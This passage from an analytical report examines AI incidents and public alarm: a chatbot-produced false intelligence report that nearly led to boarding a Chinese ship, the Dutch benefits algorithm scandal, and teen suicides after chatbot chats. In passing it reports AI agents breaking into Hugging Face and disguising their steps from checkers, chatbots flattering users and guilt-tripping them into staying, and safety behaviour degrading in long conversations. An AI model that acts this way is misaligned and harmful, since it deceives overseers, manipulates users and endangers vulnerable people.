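On 18 September 2026, CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the American military described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept it.

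An analyst in Special Operations Command wrote the report. As Schuler (2026) recounts in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the result into the military's standard format, which apparently made it look like any other intelligence report. Officials stopped the operation only when they examined the underlying material. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

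None of this has been officially confirmed. CNN relied on four unnamed people. According to the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), all four described plans to intercept the ship, two said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. Only one called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war", the phrase that most of the headlines picked up.

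Officials have said very little. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command did not answer CNN. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately reply to the news agency AFP, whose report The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Silence about a classified operation is normal and is weak evidence either way. On the same day, President Trump said he would bar CNN, Politico and MS NOW from the White House for "FICTION and LIES" (Berger, *CNN, MS NOW, Politico reporters denied access to White House*, 2026). A CNN presenter hinted that the ship story might have been one reason, but that was a guess.

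"Almost started a war" is also a judgement about events that never happened. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* judged more cautiously that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident. In a similar case in 1993, the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American ships and aircraft followed it for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found nothing. China was furious, but nobody fired a shot. An armed boarding in the middle of a war would have been riskier than an agreed search in port. But the Yinhe affair shows that intelligence agencies could make this sort of mistake long before chatbots, which makes AI's share of the blame in 2026 harder to judge. The chatbot may have contributed by letting a single analyst make the mistake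 quickly and present it in a convincing format.

The first reactions were strong but came from a small group. Raw Story's *‘Truly alarming’: Backlash erupts after false report ‘almost started a war’* (2026) quotes several journalists and a retired Navy intelligence officer, but no member of Congress. Most of the critics it quotes blamed people. The officer wrote of "pure incompetence" at the Pentagon, and a military reporter thought AI would kill us because "people are too lazy to check". The Senate held its "Rogue AI" hearing twelve days after CNN's story, but it did so because of the break-in at Hugging Face, and the ship incident does not seem to have led to its own hearing. Nobody seems to have polled the public before and after the incident, as AAA did for Tempe.

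The story might have faded for ordinary reasons. It was months old when it came out, it had no victims, and no named person could go on television to talk about it. It also competed with Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which had filled the news earlier that month.

### What does the ship warn of?

Some critics think the ship incident caused little alarm mainly because hypothetical AI disasters competed with it for attention. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, blamed a technology world too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real one. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, two of the best-known critics of large language models, then made a similar case in the Guardian. According to Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026), they used the ship to argue that policymakers pay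 too much attention to hypothetical superintelligence and too little to the use of unreliable AI where mistakes can be disastrous.

They also distrust the people who talk about superintelligence. Bender told the BBC in May that AI companies' warnings about their own products were part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, an interview published by Goodman (2026), Gebru called the companies' approach to regulation "a ploy for regulatory capture" and wanted them held liable under existing laws.

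If CNN's sources are right, the ship incident supports the first part of this argument well. A trusting user and a military in a hurry were enough to make the chatbot dangerous, even without goals of its own or great intelligence. In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" to military AI, and some of those barriers were presumably checks.

But the case gives no reason to think the other danger is imaginary. A chatbot misreading a cargo manifest in 2026 is poor evidence of what much stronger systems will do, and OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company two months before CNN's story. As for the separate claim about distraction, an experiment by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about AI catastrophe did not make people less worried about present harms. Gebru and Bender could still be right about politicians and editors,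 who have less room on their agendas than survey respondents do.

Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher, in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), recommend assessing each risk separately from the politics of risk. This helps here because someone can believe both that AI companies exaggerate their products' power for commercial reasons and that those products may become dangerous. The misidentified ship is also hard to classify as only a short-term or a long-term risk, since a war between two nuclear powers is among the catastrophes that people concerned with existential risk worry about most.

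The military could reduce both dangers by labeling any report that AI helped to write, logging what the system did, and having a second person check the original evidence before anyone sends aircraft. Similar measures would have made it easier to catch OpenAI's agents in July. Gebru prefers liability, but that normally requires somebody to have suffered harm. The Chinese ship's crew sailed on without knowing that anything had happened, so nobody had grounds to sue.

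The two camps do disagree about whether better models would help. A model that makes fewer mistakes is a large part of the answer if the danger is unreliability, and The Maritime Executive points out that the newest models fabricate less. But a better model may make things worse if the danger is a capable system with the wrong aims. The two dangers also require different checks. A second reader will catch many honest errors, but must be much more suspicious to catch agents that disguise their steps, as some did in July.

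### How other industries learn from near misses

Airlines began to share reports of their near misses after a crash that one of them could have foreseen. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington in cloud flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

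The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which started in 1976, is meant to close that gap. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send in accounts of things that nearly went wrong. NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to confess to the regulator that could punish them. Its analysts remove the names and send out alerts. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

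The nuclear industry learned in much the same way. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues in writing that the result could be much worse at full power, but the company did not pass the warning on to other plants. Eighteen months later, a similar sequence of events melted part of the core at Three Mile Island. Since then an industry body has circulated such lessons among American plants.

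For each near miss, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also calculates the probability that, given the failures that occurred, the remaining safeguards would have failed too and the core would have been damaged. An event counts as a precursor to an accident if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. A similar calculation of how close the ship incident came to fighting would need to include the chance that nobody checked the underlying intelligence in time, and the chance that a boarding turned violent. The first could be estimated only from a record of how often such errors occur and how far they get before someone catches them.

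That record may not exist. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, and that the American military has no common standard for catching AI mistakes when it selects targets. If that is true, each command is roughly where United was in 1974, with no shared system for passing on what it learns from near misses. Secrecy makes sharing harder for the military than for airlines, though a classified version of NASA's system would be possible.

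### Why a near miss can make people bolder

Without a system like that, people can draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), asked people to judge the manager of an invented space mission. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one who failed. In another experiment, people who knew of earlier near misses took greater risks than people who did not.

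NASA had made this mistake in practice. In the years before the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, hot gas repeatedly damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, but each time the shuttle returned safely. Sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) shows how engineers and managers gradually came to regard the damage as acceptable. She called this the "normalisation of deviance".

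The effect depends on how people describe the event to themselves. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, compared two ways of describing a hurricane that spared a house. People who thought of it as a disaster that did not happen became less inclined to protect themselves next time, but this false confidence went away when they thought of it as a disaster that almost happened, for example because a tree had fallen just beside the house.

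The Maritime Executive wrote that because officials caught the error in time, it was "merely a misuse of resources". On that view the safeguard worked, and the event might not count as near harm under the AI Incident Database's rules. CNN's account suggests the safeguard was less reliable, since officials looked closely only just before the operation and no common rule seems to have required them to look. The military's own view is not public. If it concluded that the safeguard worked, its analysts may now trust the chatbot a little more than they did before the spring, much as Vasquez had come to believe, after dozens of uneventful trips around the same route, that she did not need to watch the road.

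## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: bias and delayed alarm

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud between 2005 and 2019. From 2013, it used a learning algorithm to help decide whom to investigate. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021, but people seldom call it an AI warning shot.

### How the system scored families

The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs, up to 96 per cent for those on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the exact amount afterwards, so a family can end up owing money.

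Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains how the tax authority's "risk classification model" looked for incorrect claims. Its developers compared correct past applications with incorrect ones. The model then checked each new application against several dozen risk factors and added points for each that applied, so applications that more closely resembled earlier incorrect ones scored higher. The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically. It sent the highest-scoring ones to an official and suspended the family's payments, but did not tell the official why the score was high.

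One factor was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants who were not citizens scored higher. The government told Amnesty that this did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. That is hard to accept, because a model that adds points for not being Dutch is using nationality, even if it only separates Dutch from non-Dutch applicants. Low income and single parenthood also raised the score, according to *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* (Thompson, 2024). Training the model on past cases may have made the bias worse. If officials had previously checked foreigners' claims more closely, they would have found more mistakes in them, and the model would have learned to score foreigners as riskier.

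Officials could label a parent a fraudster for even a small error. The authority could demand back everything a family had received, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a late payment. Poorer families owed the most because they had received the most. Some parents lost their jobs or homes, and many suffered stress, illness or divorce.

Nobody knows exactly how many people were affected. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. Neither that figure nor the estimate of 26,000 distinguishes between families selected by the model and families selected by officials.

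### From the first complaints to the government's fall

The complaints that led to the scandal began in 2014, when the tax authority stopped paying benefits to several hundred families who used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the agency, took up their cases. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, advised her managers that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents, but they did not follow her advice. That August the National Ombudsman criticised the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 of the families. Four public advisory bodies had also warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt.

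Most Dutch people first heard of the affair in September 2018, through reporting by Jan Kleinnijenhuis of the newspaper Trouw and Pieter Klein of the broadcaster RTL. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept pressing ministers for documents, even though Omtzigt's party was in the government. Menno Snel, the junior finance minister responsible for benefits, resigned in December 2019.

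The model's use of nationality became a central issue later. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its investigation in July 2020 and called the tax office's processing of applicants' second nationalities "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper", as reported in NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). Parliament appointed a committee of inquiry the same month. The committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, on 17 December 2020. The whole cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, about seven years after the Eindhoven families lost their benefits.

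### How much of it was the algorithm's fault?

A team of officials, not the model, had singled out the Eindhoven families by investigating their agency. Officials also searched their databases by nationality, which didn't require a learning algorithm. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Some officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

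The law and the way officials applied it caused much of the harm. The tax authority held that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of childcare costs could lose the whole benefit, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this until October 2019. The authority also assumed, without checking, that anyone labelled a fraudster who owed more than €3,000 had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and it stopped those parents from repaying in instalments. This rule was simple enough to apply by hand. The authority also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a financial incentive to accuse people.

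The algorithm unfairly selected some of the families who entered this process. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens established that the model used nationality from at least March 2016 to October 2018. Without nationality in the model, the tax authority would have investigated fewer foreigners, but it would have treated the families it did investigate just as harshly. Under more forgiving rules, a high score would have led to some paperwork and a delayed payment. Amnesty calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal.

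The Eindhoven families would have suffered the same harm without the model, but a parent whom the model selected because of a foreign passport probably would not have. By the AI Incident Database's standard, the scandal therefore includes an AI incident, though one with fewer victims than the scandal as a whole.

### Why few people call it an AI warning shot

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over one weekend, whereas the harm to Dutch families built up over many years. It reached them in separate letters, and each family saw only its own file. A parent could tell that the demand for money was unjust, but not that a model had counted their citizenship against them. To see that, parents needed to know how the model scored everyone, and the tax authority kept that information to itself. Raphaële Xenidis, a specialist in discrimination law, told Thompson that "invisibility" is a big problem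 with algorithmic discrimination.

All this fits the comparison with radon, and the alarm did come late and was aimed at the institution rather than the technology. But the comparison would not have led anyone to expect alarm strong enough to bring down a government, which radon has never done. Once journalists had connected the cases, the scandal had named victims, a cover-up to expose and ministers to blame, which most cases of algorithmic bias lack.

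By the time the data protection authority reported on the model, the public had spent nearly two years learning what officials had done, and could easily see the algorithm as another example of their conduct. The model was also unimpressive technology that added up points. People who use "warning shot" to mean a sign that AI may escape human control have little reason to count it, because a more powerful version would not obviously be closer to escaping.

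Even the anger at the government had limits. Two months after the cabinet resigned, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the most seats in a general election, and he stayed in office.

### A warning about automated government

Amnesty presented the scandal as a warning in its announcement, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). Henrik Trasberg, who advises Estonia's justice ministry on new technologies, told Thompson it was "the worst fear come true" for public use of algorithms. Their larger concern is that many governments will automate suspicion in the same way. It is reasonable to call the scandal a warning shot, since a warning shot need not be about superintelligence. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, worried about AI getting out of hand even though he told Thompson, "I don't think the machines and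 robots are going to control us."

It is harder to tell whether the scandal worked as a warning. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, three months after the Dutch cabinet fell, but had been preparing it since before the parliamentary inquiry, so the scandal is more likely to have influenced what lawmakers added later. In October 2021 Amnesty called for public bodies to assess an algorithm's effect on human rights before using it. The Commission's proposal had not required this of bodies using these systems. The European Parliament added the requirement during negotiations, and the final law kept a weaker version. Campaigners and politicians often cited the Dutch case in those years, so some influence is plausible, though other groups were making the same demand.

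Dutch officials may have become more careful after the scandal. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested whether people follow an algorithm's advice more readily when it matches ethnic stereotypes. Civil servants who took part after the scandal did not. The researchers suggest that the affair had made these civil servants more alert to discrimination, but nobody had tested them before it.

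The scandal gave campaigners a strong example, but it did not make governments stop using risk-profiling algorithms. According to Thompson, the Dutch data protection authority found that the police, municipalities and other public bodies were still using discriminatory algorithms in 2023, and that "bitterly little has changed" since the scandal. Amnesty International (2026) lists similar risk-profiling systems in Denmark and France. In Sweden, an Amnesty researcher told Computer Weekly that the authorities might be sleepwalking into a scandal like the Dutch one, and that it was hard to tell how the AI Act would classify the Swedish system.

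### Are people less angry when an algorithm discriminates?

The Dutch public could direct its anger at prejudiced officials. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies, with about 3,600 participants in total, of how people react when the only culprit is a machine. Most participants read about a company that hired almost no women because the screener had rated female applicants lower. Half of them read that the screener was a human recruiter, and the other half read that it was an algorithm.

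In the main test, with 770 Americans, outrage at the discrimination averaged 73 out of 100 when a person was responsible and 61 when an algorithm was. Dividing that difference by how much individuals typically vary gives an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.42; researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Further experiments covered race and age as well as gender, with effects from 0.26 to 0.80. The smallest effect came from the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population, and is probably the best guide to how the wider public would feel.

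Bigman and colleagues think people are less angry when an algorithm discriminates because they see less prejudice in a machine. Participants rated the algorithm's prejudiced motive at 59 and the recruiter's at 75, and once the researchers took this into account, the difference in outrage disappeared. A later study supported the explanation by varying who had written the algorithm. The algorithm provoked as much outrage as a human did when its programmers worked for a firm known for treating women badly, and much less when they worked for an egalitarian firm.

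Another study fits the explanation less well. Describing the algorithm as humanlike led people to see more prejudice in it, but they were no more outraged overall. The main experiment also found no statistically significant difference in outrage among its first 240 participants, so the researchers recruited about 560 more. Adding participants after seeing the results makes a chance finding more likely, but the researchers disclosed this, and the result remained significant after a correction for it. Chance is an unlikely explanation because so many other experiments had similar results.

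Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, outrage was lower at an algorithm than at a human, and the gap was larger for those who said they knew more about AI.

The company that used the algorithm did not clearly escape blame. Before hearing of any discrimination, people were angrier at a company that screened applicants with an algorithm than at one that used a human recruiter, by 24 points to 11. After hearing of it, their anger at the company with the algorithm rose less but reached about the same level, 65 against 60. One reason for the initial anger, according to *The Technology of Outrage* (2024), is that people find it dehumanising to hand a morally serious decision to something that doesn't understand fairness. In another study, though, participants who compared two companies side by side judged the one with the biased algorithm slightly less harshly.

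For the company, the largest effect was on perceived legal liability. In the last study, 225 men rated its liability at 49 out of 100 when an algorithm had discriminated and at 67 when a recruiter had, an effect size of 0.61. But the questions were about intentional discrimination, and it is reasonable to think that a company did not intend its faulty software to discriminate, so the study does not show that people would excuse the company from paying compensation.

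### Results that point the other way

Akay, Kanero and Bagci (2026) later found the same gap in some reactions but not in others. In *When AI is sexist*, they gave people in Türkiye and the United States invented news reports about discrimination against women. Readers in both countries thought the discrimination was less threatening to women when AI was responsible than when people were, but they were just as willing to donate, protest or sign a petition for women's equal treatment. If weaker outrage does not reduce what people are prepared to do, it matters less politically than Bigman and colleagues feared, though people who say they would protest may not actually do so.

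One result directly contradicts the proposed explanation. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies in which 1,252 people attributed more sexism to an algorithm than to a person for the same act. It was a conference poster, so it deserves less weight than the longer series, but one of its authors had led that series. How people see a machine's motives may depend heavily on how researchers describe the case.

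*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports that participants who read an AI system's discriminatory reasons for a decision blamed its developer and user more, but not the system itself. The Dutch reaction was similar. Better public understanding of the technology may not change this much. In *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (2025), an experiment with 716 people, explaining that algorithms learn from past human decisions made no difference to participants' views.

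*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the scandal, which asked 2,483 people in the Netherlands about discrimination by public bodies. Participants held the public body just as responsible when an algorithm had discriminated as when a person had. The Dutch may have learned this from the scandal, so people elsewhere might answer differently. Participants held the body less responsible when an outside company had developed the algorithm, which could matter to governments that buy their software.

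## Deaths of young people after chatbot conversations: harm to identifiable victims

The parents of Sewell Setzer and the parents of Adam Raine each sued the company that made the chatbot their son had used. They could read what the chatbot had written to him, whereas the Dutch families needed journalists to show them that their problems had the same cause. Within a year of the first lawsuit, parents from both the Setzer and Raine families had testified in the Senate, and California had passed a law on companion chatbots. No court has decided whether the chatbots contributed to the deaths.

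### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Setzer, who was 14 and lived in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him to take his own life. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), which reports the allegation, also says that the conversations were sexual and that he had been struggling with his mental health. Garcia also sued Google, which had rehired the app's founders and licensed its technology in a $2.7 billion deal, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). Google said it had no part in designing or running the app.

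Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the claims proceed, including those against Google and the founders. In January 2026, before a jury had heard the claims, the companies agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others on undisclosed terms, without admitting liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case.

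Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, after lawsuits alleged that it had ties to teen suicides. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Egypt Independent, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides*, 2026). The company also faced much larger competitors. On 2 December it announced a buyer that will keep the app running, but state regulators are opposing the sale, according to a report on the bankruptcy auction in The News International (2026).

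### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Raine was 16 and lived in California. He began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024, later confided in it, and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from the people close to him and helped him plan his death. They also say that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened.

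OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the family quoted his chats selectively and that OpenAI's court filing includes "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". In the filing, OpenAI said that he had shown signs of risk for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also cited his "misuse" of the product, meaning violations of its terms of use such as getting around its safeguards. The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI was blaming a boy for using ChatGPT as it was built to be used.

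The case is moving slowly. Over the Raines' opposition, a judge joined it with 11 others against OpenAI in February 2026 and paused them until another judge could take over, according to the Superior Court of California, County of San Francisco's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Six months later the new judge was still deciding which lawyers would lead for the plaintiffs, as MLex reported in *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). More suits have followed, including one in October over the death of a 15-year-old.

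### What did the harm?

The plaintiffs mostly blame the chatbots' design. In the motion to join the cases, their lawyers listed humanlike mannerisms, flattery, a tendency to prolong conversations, and a memory that stores intimate details, and argued that these features make people psychologically dependent. Some outside evidence supports the charge against companion apps. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard examined 1,200 goodbyes from users to chatbots on six such apps, including Character.AI. In about two in five cases, the chatbot tried to keep the user talking, for example by making them feel guilty. When the researchers tried these tactics on adults in an experiment, people stayed longer. The experiment shows that the tactics work but provides little evidence about whether they endanger anyone.

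Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI came closer to measuring harm. They followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks, and the heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers did not assign anyone to use it heavily, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The study also included only adults, and a 14-year-old may respond differently.

The best evidence that safeguards weaken in long conversations comes from OpenAI itself. On the day the Raines sued, it acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly give a helpline number when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules. Microsoft had similarly blamed Sydney's outbursts on long chats in 2023. OpenAI reported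 in October 2025 that its newer models stayed reliable in more than 95 per cent of difficult long conversations, but this result comes from the company's own test, and even a small failure rate matters with hundreds of millions of users.

A model can also be too ready to agree with its user, which researchers call sycophancy and which serves a person in despair badly. Two weeks after Raine's death, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people and endorse their doubts and anger, and withdrew it within days. The update cannot have affected him, but OpenAI's account of it helps explain how sycophancy arises. The company had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward agreement. A few testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release, and its other measurements looked good.

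OpenAI points to causes other than the chatbot. Figures on users' distress are often cited in this debate. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures count people who were in distress while using ChatGPT, whatever the cause, so they are less alarming than they first appear. About one in five American high-school students told a government survey in 2023 that they had seriously considered suicide in the past year, so even a chatbot that had no effect on anyone would have many users in distress.

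Some people also credit chatbots with helping them. Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app, and 30 of them volunteered that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These students chose to use the app and reported its effect themselves, so the finding is as hard to interpret as the cases of harm.

The population figures cannot settle what happened to one boy. The Raines and OpenAI disagree about whether he would have died without ChatGPT, and the full transcripts are better evidence on that question. A history of distress does not rule out the chatbot as a contributing cause, because a bad answer can do the most harm to someone already at risk.

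### From lawsuit to law

The official response began before Raine's death. Steve Padilla, a California state senator, introduced a bill on companion chatbots in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued. Garcia campaigned for the bill. New York passed a narrower law that May.

The response sped up in late summer. On 11 September, 16 days after the Raines sued, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots' effects on children and how they make money from engagement. On 16 September Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, who held the "Rogue AI" hearing a year later. OpenAI said the same day that it would estimate users' ages and give likely minors a stricter version of ChatGPT. On 29 September it introduced parental controls, which can alert parents when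 its systems detect signs of acute distress.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Padilla's bill on 13 October. Since January 2026 it has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know are minors to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue. Some child-safety groups had withdrawn their support after late amendments weakened the bill, and Newsom vetoed a stricter bill the same day.

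Character.AI went further than the law required. On 29 October it announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s within four weeks (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The Kentucky Attorney General, who sued the company in January 2026, objected that minors could still use other features, including one that let them set up explicit and romantic stories between chatbots.

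Congress responded faster to the Raines' lawsuit than to two incidents whose victims were organisations. The Senate held a hearing three weeks after the Raines sued. The House held its hearing on the Claude spying campaign about five weeks after Anthropic disclosed it, and the Senate's hearing on the Hugging Face break-in came ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. But Garcia had waited almost 11 months after suing. The Senate was also already looking for witnesses when the Raines sued, and Hawley was investigating Meta because Reuters had reported in mid-August that the company's internal rules let its chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children.

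The incidents differed more clearly in what people asked for afterwards. After the spying campaign, members of Congress wanted better defences, many of them built with AI. After the break-in at Hugging Face, they disagreed about whether to slow AI companies down. After the deaths, politicians from both parties wanted to restrict chatbots, and one company withdrew its main feature from a whole age group.

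The law made this easier. Parents can sue over a child's death, and Garcia's lawyers included a firm set up in 2021 to bring such cases against social media companies. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, using a consumer-protection approach that had already won $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that rules should apply to the whole industry. Nothing comparable existed for a company whose servers had been entered by someone else's AI agents.

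### One child and a statistic

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will send money to save a six-year-old girl who needs an operation, but few will be upset by a tax cut that lets hospitals deteriorate and causes more deaths. Psychologists call this the identifiable-victim effect. In an experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007), people who had just earned $5 gave a charity an average of $2.38 if they read about Rokia, a hungry girl in Mali, $1.14 if they read statistics about millions of hungry people, and $1.43 if they read both.

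The identifiable victim effect is weaker than its reputation. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley (2016) combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of .05 between identifying a victim and helping. The correlation was stronger when the victim was a single child, shown in a photograph, who was not to blame for their situation. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2023) repeated the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 people and found no effect.

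Sympathy for identifiable victims doesn't fully explain the response to the two deaths. Setzer and Raine do fit the conditions under which the effect seems strongest, and harm to children ranks high in tests of which messages about AI worry people. But experiments on donations measure what a stranger gives after reading a few lines, and the parents did much more than supply a photograph. They read the transcripts, hired lawyers, answered senators' questions and kept campaigning after news coverage faded. The 1.2 million people in OpenAI's estimate have no spokesman, and neither did the crew of the Chinese ship.

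An earlier death suggests how much it matters that a victim is publicly identified. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man in his thirties, whom it called "Pierre", had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on an app called Chai. He left a widow, but his real name was not made public, and the story led to no campaign like Garcia's. This is only weak evidence, because he was also an adult and far fewer people used chatbots then.

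Attention to identifiable victims can prompt policy, but it can also distort it. John McGinnis, a law professor quoted by JURIST, opposes making AI companies pay for harm regardless of fault, because courts would see the people injured and overlook those who quietly benefit from the technology. The 30 Replika users are examples of people who benefited, if their accounts are right. His argument is a good reason to count both the people harmed and the people helped, but a weaker reason to leave known failures unfixed, since a chatbot can respond properly to a suicidal teenager and still keep its benefits.

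### Faulty product or failure of control?

Nate Soares, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it, sees Raine's death as an early sign of that danger. He told the Guardian in September 2025 that OpenAI did not want or intend ChatGPT to behave as it did with Raine, and that the same problem would be catastrophic in a much more intelligent system. On this reading, the deaths are cases of misalignment, because training produced behavior the developer did not intend. The developer learned of that behavior from a lawsuit.

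The sycophancy episode supports Soares. OpenAI rewarded its model for winning users' approval, the model became flattering, and the company did not notice until the public did. But in October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its rules on conversations about self-harm to keep users engaged. If that is true, the company had more control than Soares suggests and used it badly. The Raines' allegations could all be true without being evidence about superintelligence.

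Many of those who responded treated the deaths as a self-contained consumer-safety problem. Age checks, break reminders and parental alerts would make sense even if AI never improved again, but they would do nothing about a system that deceives its developers. By the definition used here, the deaths were a warning shot for anyone who now expects chatbots to harm many more children. There is much less evidence that the deaths made people worry about losing control of AI.

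Some politicians do connect the two. Two weeks after the parents testified, Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make developers submit advanced AI systems to federal testing, partly because of the risk of losing control of them. The senators had been proposing AI rules together since 2023, though, so the testimony may have changed little. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states that sued in October 2026 raised both dangers in their complaints. The states accuse ChatGPT of encouraging suicide and violence, and they cite the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that OpenAI's agents can act against users' intentions. Lawyers tend to include every claim that might succeed, so this doesn't show that the deaths led anyone to fear rogue agents. Iowa, however, has added a separate count over how OpenAI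 tests autonomous agents.

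## How the source of harm changes concern: polls and experiments

Americans are more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous AI agents doing so. When Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked them to choose, 52 per cent chose humans and 33 per cent chose autonomous agents. Another 12 per cent had no opinion, and 2 per cent volunteered that there would be no harm. Fewer people chose autonomous agents even though the agents had just had two months of bad publicity. The results came out on 30 September, the day of the Senate's "Rogue AI" hearing and five weeks after the investigators published their findings on the Hugging Face break-in.

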